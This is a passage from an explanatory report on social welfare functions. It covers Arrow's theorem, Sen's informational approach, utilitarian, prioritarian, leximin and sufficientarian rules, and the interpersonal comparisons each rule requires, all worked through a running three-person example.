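# Social welfare functions: combining individual utilities, inequality aversion and the comparisons between people they require

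## What a social welfare function does

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes according to how well off each person is in them. Economists use such rules to judge policies, public projects and distributions of income, and moral philosophers use them to state exactly what a theory such as utilitarianism implies. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938, and Paul Samuelson made it famous in a 1947 book. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow gave the same name to a different kind of procedure and proved that no such procedure can meet a handful of conditions that seem mild. Many economists took this result to mean that the field was finished. From 1970 onwards, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that the impossibility arises because Arrow's procedures use so little information, and most later work builds on that argument.

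In this report, a utility is a number representing how well off a person is in an outcome. Economists also use the word for how strongly someone prefers an outcome, which can differ from how well off they are in it. A utility vector lists everyone's utilities in one outcome. Welfarism is the view that only these utilities matter to how outcomes rank.

### Options that help some people and hurt others

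Some collective choices need no theory. If everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the first is better. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. The strong Pareto principle also applies when at least one person gains and nobody loses.

Most contested choices make some people better off and others worse off, and the Pareto principle cannot rank such options. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999) describes how economists of the 1940s, who had given up comparing one person's utility with another's, tried to base welfare economics on Pareto comparisons alone. This left them unable to judge distribution. If a cake is divided among people who each want as much of it as possible, any change that gives one person more gives someone else less, so even a division in which one person gets the whole cake is efficient. Majority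 voting doesn't resolve the problem either. Whatever the division among three people, two of them can outvote the third and split the third person's share, and the new division can be overturned in the same way.

A small example makes the problem concrete. A decision-maker must choose between three options, A, B and C, which affect Ana, Ben and Chloe:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Product | Lowest |
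|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 11 | 21 | 99 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 216 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 150 | 5 |

Ana does best under C, while Ben and Chloe do best under A. No option is better than another for all three people, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank any of them. If we move from C to A, Ana loses 4, Ben gains 4 and Chloe gains 5, and someone has to judge whether the gains justify the loss. Adding the utilities ranks A first, multiplying them ranks B first, and looking only at the worst-off person ranks C first. All three rules use the same nine numbers, so choosing between them is an ethical question that no further fact about Ana, Ben or Chloe would resolve.

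### Three objects with one name

Bergson and Samuelson's social welfare function, W(u₁, …, uₙ), evaluates an outcome from the utilities of everyone in a society, and it rises whenever one person's utility rises and nobody else's falls. It is defined for a given society, whose members' preferences are taken as they are. Bergson wanted to make explicit the value judgments that economists had left implicit in their claims about efficiency. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, point out that the shape of W was left open apart from this Pareto condition. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible". The total and the product in the table are both legitimate choices of W, and the concept gives no reason to prefer one. Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude, and it is hard to disagree, that the concept was useless for policy decisions.

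Arrow's social welfare function is a procedure that combines individual rankings into a single social ranking. Its input is a profile, which lists each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed. Arrow wanted to choose the procedure before learning what people prefer, so it must assign a social ranking to every possible profile. With three options, each person has 13 possible rankings, so three people have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles. Samuelson, who disliked the shared name, preferred to call it a constitutional function.

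Arrow asked that the procedure meet these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for every logically possible profile.
- Social ordering: its output is always a complete ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking follows in every profile, whatever the others want.
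- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two options against each other.

Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two options and a finite number of people, no procedure meets all five.

Two familiar voting methods each fail one of the conditions. Suppose one person ranks x over y over z, another ranks y over z over x, and a third ranks z over x over y. A majority prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z, and a majority prefers z to x. Because of this cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century, majority voting fails the ordering condition. The Borda count, which awards points for places in each person's list, always produces an ordering but fails independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with four candidates and three voters, in which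 first place earns four points and last place earns one. One voter ranks the candidates w, x, y, z and the other two rank them x, w, y, z, so x beats w by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves x to the bottom of the list, x drops to 9 points and w wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about whether w is better than x.

Samuelson denied that Arrow's theorem refuted the function he and Bergson had proposed, because their function needs only the actual preference profile, whereas Arrow's proof needs many profiles. Sen replied that a function meant for any society must be defined for any profile, and that Samuelson was really rejecting the independence condition, which requires consistency between profiles. In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, produced versions of the theorem that use a single profile. They replaced independence with neutrality,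 which requires society to rank two pairs of options the same way if the pattern of individual preferences is the same for both pairs. Samuelson thought this condition gratuitous and saw that dictatorship follows from it almost immediately. Fleurbaey and Mongin criticize parts of Samuelson's case but agree that neither Arrow's theorem nor its successors refute the Bergson–Samuelson function. However, the function is only a general form, and they propose to give it content from theories of fair allocation, which compare people's situations through the bundles of goods that each person finds equally good. Defining the function as a total, product or minimum of utilities instead requires utilities that can be compared between people.

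### Why rankings are not enough

When the only input is rankings, neutrality is objectionable because it makes a rule treat a transfer from rich to poor the same as a transfer from poor to rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is destitute. Paul favors a proposal to take a little from Peter and give it to him, and Peter opposes it. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favor a transfer from Peter to himself and Peter would still oppose it, and the rule uses only this pattern of preferences.

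Arrow did not explicitly require the procedure to ignore what the options are. But Sen observes that Arrow's conditions together entail this, because they allow only voting-type rules, which depend on who is for and who is against each option. Since the rankings also leave out who is worse off and who stands to gain more, the procedure cannot take inequality into account.

The example shows the same gap. Suppose that option A gave Ben 7 instead of 9 and Chloe 10 instead of 11. Ben and Chloe would still rank A over B over C, and Ana would still rank them in the reverse order. Arrow's procedures use only these rankings, so each would return the same social ranking as before. But the total for A would fall from 21 to 18, below B's 19, so a utilitarian would switch from A to B.

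Sen's remedy was to change the input to a list of utility functions, one for each person, that assign a number to every option. The output is still a social ranking, and Sen called the new rule a social welfare functional. Nebel (2023) explains in *Ethics without numbers* that Arrow's conditions have close analogues for these functionals, and that the analogues are consistent with one another. For example, ranking options by the utility of the worst-off person satisfies them all. This rule produces a ranking without cycles for any list of utility functions. If everyone's utility is higher under one option, the lowest utility is higher too, so the rule ranks that option above the other. The ranking of two options depends only on the utilities in those two, and nobody is a dictator, because the worst-off person may be anyone.

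Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds even if utilities record how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as they permit no comparison between people. Interpersonal comparisons, which relate one person's utility level, gain or loss to another's, make it possible to avoid this result, and quite modest ones are enough. The worst-off rule, for example, requires only information about who is better off than whom.

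### From whole profiles to lists of numbers

A social welfare functional's ranking of two options could in principle depend on what those options are as well as on how well off people are in them. The welfarism theorem gives three conditions under which it depends only on how well off people are. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, trace the theorem to work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in 1977 and by Peter Hammond in 1979. Unrestricted domain now means that the functional covers every possible profile of utility functions. Pareto indifference requires that two options be ranked as equally good if each person has the same utility in both. Independence requires that if two profiles agree on everyone's utility in x and in y, the functional ranks x against y the same way under both. Provided there are at least three options, a functional with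 unrestricted domain satisfies Pareto indifference and independence exactly when it ranks options in every profile by applying a single ranking to their utility vectors.

To prove the theorem, suppose that in profile P the options x and y have utility vectors u and v, and that in profile Q two other options, z and w, have those same vectors. Welfarism requires that z rank against w in Q as x ranks against y in P. Because the domain is unrestricted, there is a profile M in which x and z both have vector u while y and w both have vector v. By independence, x ranks against y in M as it does in P. By Pareto indifference, x is exactly as good as z in M, and y is exactly as good as w, so z ranks against w as x ranks against y. By independence again, z ranks against w in Q as it does in M. If the two pairs share an option, the argument goes through another option as an intermediate step, which is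 why the theorem needs at least three options.

One can then ignore profiles and ask directly whether (1, 9, 11) is better or worse than (4, 6, 9). A social welfare function, in the sense that matters for choosing between totals, products and minimums, is a ranking of such lists. The Pareto principles carry over directly, so a list with a higher number in every place is better. Anonymity also carries over. It requires that shuffling the utilities among people make no difference, so (1, 9, 11) is exactly as good as (11, 1, 9). This rules out dictators and, more generally, prevents any person from counting for more than another because of who they are. The total, the product and the minimum all satisfy anonymity.

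Pareto indifference is the main ethical assumption among the theorem's three conditions. Blackorby and Bossert defend it with the political theorist Robert Goodin's argument that if one option is better than another, it should be better for at least one person, since otherwise society risks making empty gestures. Critics answer that rights, desert and responsibility matter too, so two outcomes with identical utilities can differ in value if one came about through theft. The usual reply is that well-being can be one consideration among several. However, Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, found that even combining utilities with other considerations in one ranking requires comparisons of how well off different people are.

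### What the numbers take for granted

The table of utilities for Ana, Ben and Chloe contains much more than their three rankings, and asking them which option they prefer would not provide this extra information. The table implies that Ben is better off than Ana under option A, and that Ben's gain of 4 in moving from C to A is as large as Ana's loss of 4. The product of their utilities also depends on where zero lies.

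The economist Lionel Robbins denied in 1938 that there was any basis for comparing one person's utility with another's: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Arrow built his 1951 framework on the same view. Sen counters with the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the Romans who suffered in the fire. That seems right, and it is enough to show that some comparisons between people make sense, but it falls far short of showing that a loss of 4 for Ana equals a gain of 4 for Ben. We can stipulate such numbers in an invented example, but anyone making a real decision has to justify them.

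## Choosing the rule for ranking distributions

Suppose we have settled how well off Ana, Ben and Chloe would be under each of three options: A = (1, 9, 11), B = (4, 6, 9) and C = (5, 5, 6). Ranking by the total favors A, by the product B, and by the minimum C, and there are infinitely many other rules. No proof establishes which rule is right, but economists and philosophers can work out what each one implies and compare that with judgments they are confident about. They also state general conditions, called axioms, which show exactly where two rules differ.

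### The formulas

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities,

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

on the idea that a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it.

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have. A prioritarian rule puts each utility through a function g before adding:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ).

The function has to be strictly increasing, so that every gain raises the score, and strictly concave, meaning its graph flattens as it rises. An extra unit for Ana at level 1 then adds more to the score than an extra unit for Ben at level 9.

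The isoelastic family, also called the Atkinson family after the economist Anthony Atkinson, uses g(u) = u^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log u when γ = 1. γ (gamma) sets how fast the weight on a gain falls as its recipient becomes better off. At γ = 0 the rule is the utilitarian sum. At γ = 1 it adds the logarithms of utilities. This sum is the logarithm of their product, so the rule ranks outcomes by that product, which economists call Nash welfare. The formula doesn't work for negative utilities or, once γ reaches 1, for zero.

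The Kolm–Pollak family, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, uses an exponential function instead:

W = −(e^(−γu₁) + … + e^(−γuₙ)).

Blackorby and Bossert note that this rule approaches utilitarianism as γ shrinks to zero and the worst-off rule as γ grows without limit. How much more Ana's next unit of utility counts than Ben's depends on the ratio of their utilities under an isoelastic rule and on the difference between them under a Kolm–Pollak rule.

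Maximin ranks outcomes only by the utility of the worst-off person. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

Rank-weighted rules, which are related to the Gini measure of inequality, first sort the utilities from lowest to highest and then add them with shrinking positive weights:

W = k₁u₍₁₎ + k₂u₍₂₎ + … + kₙu₍ₙ₎, with k₁ > k₂ > … > kₙ.

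Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility. A person's weight depends on their rank, not on their absolute level of utility.

Sufficientarian rules give priority to people below some threshold t, the level at which a person has enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a version taken from the philosopher Roger Crisp. This rule first lowers every utility above t to t, applies a concave function g to each result, and adds them up. If two outcomes tie, it goes back to the original utilities, raises those below t to t, and compares the plain sums.

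The example shows how far these formulas disagree:

| Rule | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 21 | 19 | 16 | A, B, C |
| Isoelastic, γ = 0.5 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 13.8 | B, A, C |
| Nash welfare (γ = 1) | 99 | 216 | 150 | B, C, A |
| Isoelastic, γ = 4 | −0.3340 | −0.0072 | −0.0069 | C, B, A |
| Kolm–Pollak, γ = 0.5 | −0.62 | −0.20 | −0.21 | B, C, A |
| Rank weights 3, 2, 1 | 32 | 33 | 31 | B, A, C |
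| Maximin and leximin (lowest utility) | 1 | 4 | 5 | C, B, A |
| Sufficientarian, t = 5, g = √u | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 | C, B, A |

As γ rises, the option ranked first under the isoelastic rule changes from A to B near γ = 0.39 and from B to C near 3.6. Option A is last by about 0.75. The Kolm–Pollak ranking makes the same two switches at about 0.09 and 0.66, but the two gammas measure different things, so these lower values don't indicate greater aversion to inequality.

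### Axioms that separate the rules

Nebel's *Utils and Shmutils* (2021) sets out the axioms that the legal scholar Matthew Adler uses to compare such rules. Every rule on Adler's list satisfies anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, so the rules differ in which conditions about distribution they satisfy.

The Pigou–Dalton principle, which goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920, concerns pure transfers, in which one person loses some utility, another gains exactly as much, and nobody else's utility changes. Under the principle, a pure transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off person is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them. For example, if we take 2 from Chloe in option B and give it to Ana, the utilities become (6, 6, 7), which is better than B. A utilitarian is indifferent, because the total is 19 both before and after. Adler also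 considers a minimal version, on which some of these gap-shrinking transfers are improvements and no pure transfer from a worse-off to a better-off person is.

Separability requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the utility levels of people who are equally well off in both. A separable rule therefore lets us ignore those people when comparing the two outcomes.

Continuity requires that if x is better than y, any outcome close enough to x is also better than y. Leximin violates it. It ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2), but if the first person loses even a millionth of a unit in (1, 3), the ranking flips.

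| Rule | Strong Pareto | Pigou–Dalton | Minimal Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian (isoelastic and Kolm–Pollak with γ above 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sufficientarian | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

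Maximin, which is not on Adler's list, fails both strong Pareto and separability, as Blackorby and Bossert observe. It fails strong Pareto because if Ben and Chloe both rose to 9 in option C while Ana stayed at 5, the lowest utility would still be 5, so maximin would not count the change as an improvement. It fails separability because if a fourth person had a utility of 0 in every option, maximin would rank all three options as equally good. It also fails Pigou–Dalton, since a transfer from Chloe to Ben in option B leaves Ana's 4 as the lowest utility. Leximin satisfies all three conditions, which is why most discussions of priority for the worst off concern leximin.

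Only prioritarian rules have no "No" in their row, and this isn't because the rivals were chosen selectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that any welfarist ranking, defined here as one that satisfies Pareto and anonymity, must be prioritarian if it also satisfies Pigou–Dalton, separability and continuity. Anyone who accepts Pareto and anonymity but rejects prioritarianism must therefore reject at least one of the other three conditions.

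### Whether it matters who gains

John Harsanyi's famous argument for adding utilities, set out in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), starts from the difference between personal and moral preferences. Someone who prefers capitalism because they would be rich under it is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, they would have to choose as if they had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n people in society. Harsanyi holds that a rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which in this lottery is the average of everyone's utilities. The average is 7 under A, about 6.3 under B and about 5.3 under C. When the population is fixed, ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the total.

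The equal chances are easy to defend as a way of being impartial. Moving from them to the average is harder to defend, because it requires assuming that a chooser should not be especially cautious about ending up as Ana. The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the equal chances but lets the chooser give extra weight to bad results, which leads to rank-weighted sums instead of the average.

The main objection to the sum is that a gain adds the same amount whoever receives it. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in a 1991 lecture discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, used a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The family can move to the city, where the sick child can get treatment, or to the suburbs, which would be better for the healthy child. Parfit put the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburbs,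 and the sick child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburbs. The sum is higher in the suburbs, 34 to 30. Parfit thought that the smaller benefit to the sick child could matter more, because "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are".

This principle does not settle the case by itself. Nash welfare is 200 for the city and 225 for the suburbs, so it ranks the suburbs higher, as utilitarianism does. An isoelastic rule ranks the city higher only when γ is above roughly 1.9. Someone who is confident that the family should move to the city, and who accepts Parfit's numbers and an isoelastic rule, must therefore give quite strong priority to the worse off.

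Utilitarians have a good reply to one version of the objection. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, point out that a rule can be indifferent to how a fixed total of utility is spread and still be sensitive to income inequality and special needs. A hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so adding utilities already favors a good deal of redistribution. Many people who think they are averse to inequality in utility may be responding to this effect instead. But the reply doesn't help with Nagel's case, where the numbers already measure how much good each move would do each child.

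Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, argues directly for the disputed axiom. Each person has a claim in favor of the distribution in which they are better off. A pure transfer involves only two claims, one for it and one against it, with equal amounts at stake. If people's levels of well-being affect the strength of their claims at all, the worse-off person has the stronger claim, and the transfer is an improvement. Adler restricts the principle to cases where the worse-off person isn't responsible for being worse off. The argument shows that a utilitarian must deny that levels have any effect on claims, in which case the two claims tie, but it doesn't refute that position.

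In their arguments, neither Parfit nor Adler treats equality as good in itself. Suppose that Ben and Chloe fell to Ana's level under option A, so that everyone had 1. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to call this change an improvement in one respect, although it benefits nobody. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians avoid it because they are concerned with low levels of well-being rather than the gaps between people. Parfit compared the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

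However, the disagreement with egalitarians is more about reasons than rankings. By the Decomposition Theorem, any welfarist ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton and continuity can be represented by total utility minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian could therefore accept every ranking an isoelastic rule produces but justify it differently.

### Absolute priority for the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls defended the difference principle, which judges a society's institutions by how they treat the least advantaged. He applied it to an index of "primary goods", the all-purpose means that people need whatever their aims, and not to utility. In *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons*, d'Aspremont (1994) translates the principle into leximin, a ranking of utility vectors that he describes as the most egalitarian criterion compatible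 with the Pareto principle.

Rawls, like Harsanyi, imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, but he rejected treating every place as equally likely. Harsanyi took Rawls to be relying on maximin as a general rule for choice under uncertainty, and attacked that rule with the example of a New Yorker who can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight, which might crash. Someone following maximin looks only at the worst possible result of each option, so they could never take the better job, however safe the flight. Harsanyi argued that this amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one or nearly one, which nothing about the situation justifies.

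This is a convincing criticism of maximin as advice to a gambler. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that maximin as a criterion of equity and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "are two very different things", and offers reasons for the criterion that are meant not to depend on the rule. Nagel, whom Adler quotes, gives an argument of that kind. He thinks we should meet the most urgent needs first, regardless of how many people have less urgent ones, because one person in a desperate state should not lose out merely because small gains to many comfortable people add up to a large total.

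A drawback of leximin is that gains to others, however large, can never outweigh a loss to the worst off. It ranks C, at (5, 5, 6), above an option that gives Ana 4.99 and both Ben and Chloe 1,000. Harsanyi imagines a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug. Rawls thought it right to refuse such trades, because favoring one person on the ground that more good would result means treating the other merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource to which they have no prior right is not using them, and that if it were, withholding the drug from the patient who could recover would be even worse.

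Rawls also answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which applies to the basic institutions of society and not to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi responded by enlarging the example to a country that has to decide whether scarce medical resources go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. If the principle changes with scale, a defender of maximin has to say at what number of people it changes and why. Institutions might differ from individual choices for reasons other than size, but a principle for institutions should presumably cover a national health budget. Harsanyi's objection succeeds against leximin as a general ranking of utilities, but it applies less directly to Rawls's own principle, which uses a narrower list of goods.

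Harsanyi accepted that maximin could be a practical approximation in subjects such as optimal taxation, because it needs less detailed comparisons between people than the utilitarian sum does.

A prioritarian with a high γ can come close to leximin while still allowing some trades, and how many depends on γ. At γ = 4, no gain to Ben and Chloe, however large, could make up for Ana's fall from 5 to 3 in option C. Each further unit of utility adds so much less to the score than the last that their gains can add only a limited amount. Unlike leximin, though, the rule would accept Ana's loss if enough other people gained.

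### Bystanders

Rank-weighted rules appeal to people who think it matters how a person fares relative to others. These rules fail separability because a person's weight depends on their position in the whole population. The example shows this if we add a fourth person, Dana, whose utility is the same under A and B, and use the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. If Dana's utility is 0, A scores 32 and B scores 33, but if it is 20, A scores 73 and B scores 72. The ranking changes because Ana's weight is three times Chloe's when Dana is at the bottom, but only twice Chloe's when Dana is at the top.

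Dana might live on another planet or have died four thousand years ago. Parfit made this point against average utilitarianism, under which it can be wrong to have a child now because the ancient Egyptians lived very well. He said that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to a decision about having children. The same objection applies to rank weights. Anyone who applied them to the whole of humanity would also face the practical problem of needing to know the well-being of people whom no present decision can affect.

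The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that bystanders matter. In a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, space travelers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. Temkin thinks the travelers should be willing to sacrifice more if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if they are better off, even though the inhabitants' own well-being and the benefit to them are the same. Prioritarians can explain the difference as regret that the asteroid can't go to worse-off people elsewhere, while holding that helping the people within reach is worth just as much in both cases.

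That explanation accounts for much of what makes the asteroid case persuasive, and the Egyptian example is at least as persuasive in the other direction. Even so, separability is less secure than Pigou–Dalton. Adler accepts both, but he says that separability is more contestable and argues for Pigou–Dalton without relying on it.

### Thresholds

Sufficientarians doubt that the worse off should have priority at every level of well-being. Favoring the poor over the rich is natural, but favoring the rich over the super-rich is much less so. Crisp explains this by compassion and sets a threshold at the level where compassion for a person ends. His rule gives priority to the worse off below that threshold and counts only total well-being above it.

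In the running example, the threshold t determines which distribution ranks first. If t is 1 or lower, nobody falls below it and A ranks first on total utility. If t is above 1 and no higher than 4, Ana falls below it only under A, so B and C tie on the main score and B ranks first on the tie-breaker. If t is above 4 and no higher than 6, C ranks first. Moving the threshold from 4 to 4.1 therefore reverses the ranking of B and C. The rule also gives anyone below the threshold absolute priority over people above it. The objection to leximin therefore applies again at the threshold, because a tiny loss to one person just below it outweighs any gains to any number of people just above it.

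Crisp appeals to compassion to make the threshold less arbitrary, but it is doubtful that compassion stops at any particular level. The philosopher Nils Holtug compares a population in which half the people live for 300 years and half for 100 with one in which everybody lives for 200. If well-being is proportional to length of life and 100 years is enough, a sufficientarian must call the two equally good. Most people would probably share out a life-extending drug evenly, which suggests that the worse off still have priority well above any plausible level of sufficiency.

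One remedy is to keep the threshold but apply a concave function both above and below it. This satisfies Pigou–Dalton everywhere, but people below the threshold still have absolute priority over those above it. A continuous prioritarian rule drops the threshold but keeps the idea behind it, since it can give gains at high levels very small but positive weight.

### Priority or a change of scale

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a rival to utilitarianism. The isoelastic rule with γ = 1 adds up the logarithms of people's utilities. If we relabel those logarithms as the utilities themselves, option A becomes roughly (0, 2.2, 2.4), B becomes (1.4, 1.8, 2.2) and C becomes (1.6, 1.6, 1.8). Their sums give the same ranking as Nash welfare, with B first, C second and A last. The rule that seemed to give Ana extra weight is then an ordinary utilitarian sum on another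 scale.

Prioritarians answer, in an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from Adler's work, that the two scales imply different facts about well-being. On the original scale, Ana's rise from 1 to 4 is as large as Ben's fall from 9 to 6. On the logarithmic scale, it is more than three times as large. A measure of well-being should be plausible in its own right, not adjusted afterwards to make a favored moral ranking come out as a sum. This answer works if there is an independent way to tell whether Ana's gain equals Ben's loss. Without one, the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians has no definite content, because nothing determines which numbers to add.

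## Finding out which comparisons the rule needs

If the utilities of Ana, Ben and Chloe represent only who is better off than whom, replacing them all with their logarithms changes no fact about the three people. A ranking that changes after the replacement therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. Economists have a test that detects this dependence and so shows which comparisons between people each rule requires.

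### How the test works

Temperature scales raise the same issue. It is meaningless to call a day at 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as a day at 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But we can meaningfully say that the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, because this is true on both scales.

To test a rule, we decide what information the utilities carry, list every way of rewriting them that preserves this information, and apply each rewriting to both of the outcomes we want to rank. If the ranking ever changes, the rule relies on information we don't have. An invariance condition requires that the ranking never change under these rewritings. Blackorby and colleagues similarly call a statement meaningful if it is true under every permitted rewriting or false under every one.

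One failure is enough to disqualify a rule, but one success proves little. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 10 leaves the Nash welfare ranking as it was, for example, while adding 10 to everyone's utilities changes it. (Some theorists doubt that a good rule has to pass the test at all, as Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, notes, but most of the literature assumes that it does.)

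The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison that utilities might support. A level comparison compares how well off one person is in some outcome with how well off someone is in another. A unit comparison gives the ratio between one person's gain or loss and another's. A zero comparison places a person above, at or below some fixed point.

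When utilities record more information, fewer rewritings preserve it, so more rules pass. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, give formulas that show how much information even level comparisons add. With three people, three options and no ties, there are 6³ = 216 possible combinations of separate personal rankings. If we can also compare levels between people, we have a single ranking of nine positions (Ana in A, Ana in B, Ben in A and so on), with 9! = 362,880 possible orders.

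The table lists the main scale types, where a is any positive number, b is any number and φ is any increasing function. A subscript i means the rewriting may differ from person to person. Without the subscript, the same rewriting applies to everyone's utilities.

| Scale type | Permitted rewriting | Example of a meaningful statement | Rules that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison between people | φᵢ(uᵢ) | Ana is better off in B than in A | Dictatorship only |
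| Cardinal, no comparison between people | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Ana gains three times as much from A to B as from B to C | Dictatorship only |
| Comparable levels | φ(uᵢ) | In A, Ana is worse off than Ben | Maximin, leximin |
| Comparable units | auᵢ + bᵢ | From C to A, Ben gains as much as Ana loses | Utilitarian sum |
| Cardinal full comparability | auᵢ + b | Both of the previous two | Utilitarian sum, rank-weighted, maximin, leximin |
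| Common translation scale | uᵢ + b | Ana gains exactly 3 from A to B | Those for full comparability, plus Kolm–Pollak |
| Common ratio scale | auᵢ | In A, Ben is nine times as well off as Ana | Those for full comparability, plus isoelastic rules if utilities are positive |
| Separate ratio scales | aᵢuᵢ | Ana is four times as well off in B as in A | Nash welfare if utilities are positive |

Dictatorship passes in every row. The sufficientarian rule with its threshold fixed at 5 fails in every row, because adding 10 to every utility, or multiplying every utility by 10, puts all three people above the threshold and changes the rule's choice from C to A.

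### No comparisons between people

Blackorby and Bossert restate Arrow's theorem for rankings of utility vectors. If utilities record only each person's own ranking, the only rules that satisfy weak Pareto and continuity are dictatorships, which rank outcomes by the utility of one particular person. If we also require anonymity, no rule qualifies, even without continuity.

An example with two people shows the clash between anonymity and weak Pareto. By anonymity, (1, 2) is exactly as good as (2, 1). From the first list to the second, person 1 gains and person 2 loses. Since we may rewrite each person's utilities separately, we can turn this pair of lists into any other pair with the same pattern, so all such pairs must be ties. Then (1, 2) is exactly as good as (10, 0), and (10, 0) is exactly as good as (5, 5). So (1, 2) is exactly as good as (5, 5), which violates weak Pareto because both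 people are better off in (5, 5).

Cardinal utility also records how large a person's gains are relative to each other. Sen proved that this extra information doesn't help, and we can see why from the two-person argument. To get from (2, 1) to (10, 0), we rewrote the first person's 1 and 2 as 1 and 10. A cardinal scale permits this change too, because it amounts to multiplying by 9 and subtracting 8.

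Blackorby and Bossert prove the general point in the same way. A ranking of two options uses only two numbers for each person, and a straight line passes through any two points. For example, an ordinal scale permits rewriting Ana's 1 in option A and 4 in option B as 100 and 101, and multiplying by 1/3 and adding 99⅔ gives the same numbers. For any given pair of options, a cardinal rewriting can match every ordinal one, so a ranking that is invariant to all cardinal rewritings is also invariant to all ordinal ones. Arrow's result then follows as before. Roberts traces the failure to the independence condition. The additional information in cardinal utility concerns at least three options, such as whether Ana gains more from A to B than from B to C, and independence forbids using the third option to rank the other two.

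### Comparable levels

Suppose we know who is better off than whom across all the options, but not by how much. If we replace the example's utilities of 1, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 11 with 1, 4, 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, their order stays the same, but the totals become 11.5 for A, 14.3 for B and 15.1 for C, which reverses the utilitarian ranking. The lowest utilities are still 1, 4 and 5, so maximin and leximin rank the options as before.

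If only utility levels can be compared between people, the rules that satisfy anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity are those that depend on a single position in the order from worst off to best off. One is maximin, and another uses the middle position and would choose A, where the middle person has 9. None of these rules satisfies strong Pareto, because gains at other positions don't affect the ranking.

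Leximin does satisfy it, but it is not continuous. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that, for three or more people, leximin is the only rule on this scale that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a condition called minimal equity. Minimal equity requires only that there be at least one case in which raising a worse-off person and lowering a better-off one, without reversing their order, does not make things worse. It is included to exclude leximin's mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best off.

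Such a mild condition leads to a rule as extreme as leximin because we have so little information. If we can't say how Ben's gain compares in size with Ana's loss, no gain can be large enough to outweigh a loss, and someone has to have absolute priority. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use leximin only when levels are all we know.

### Comparable units

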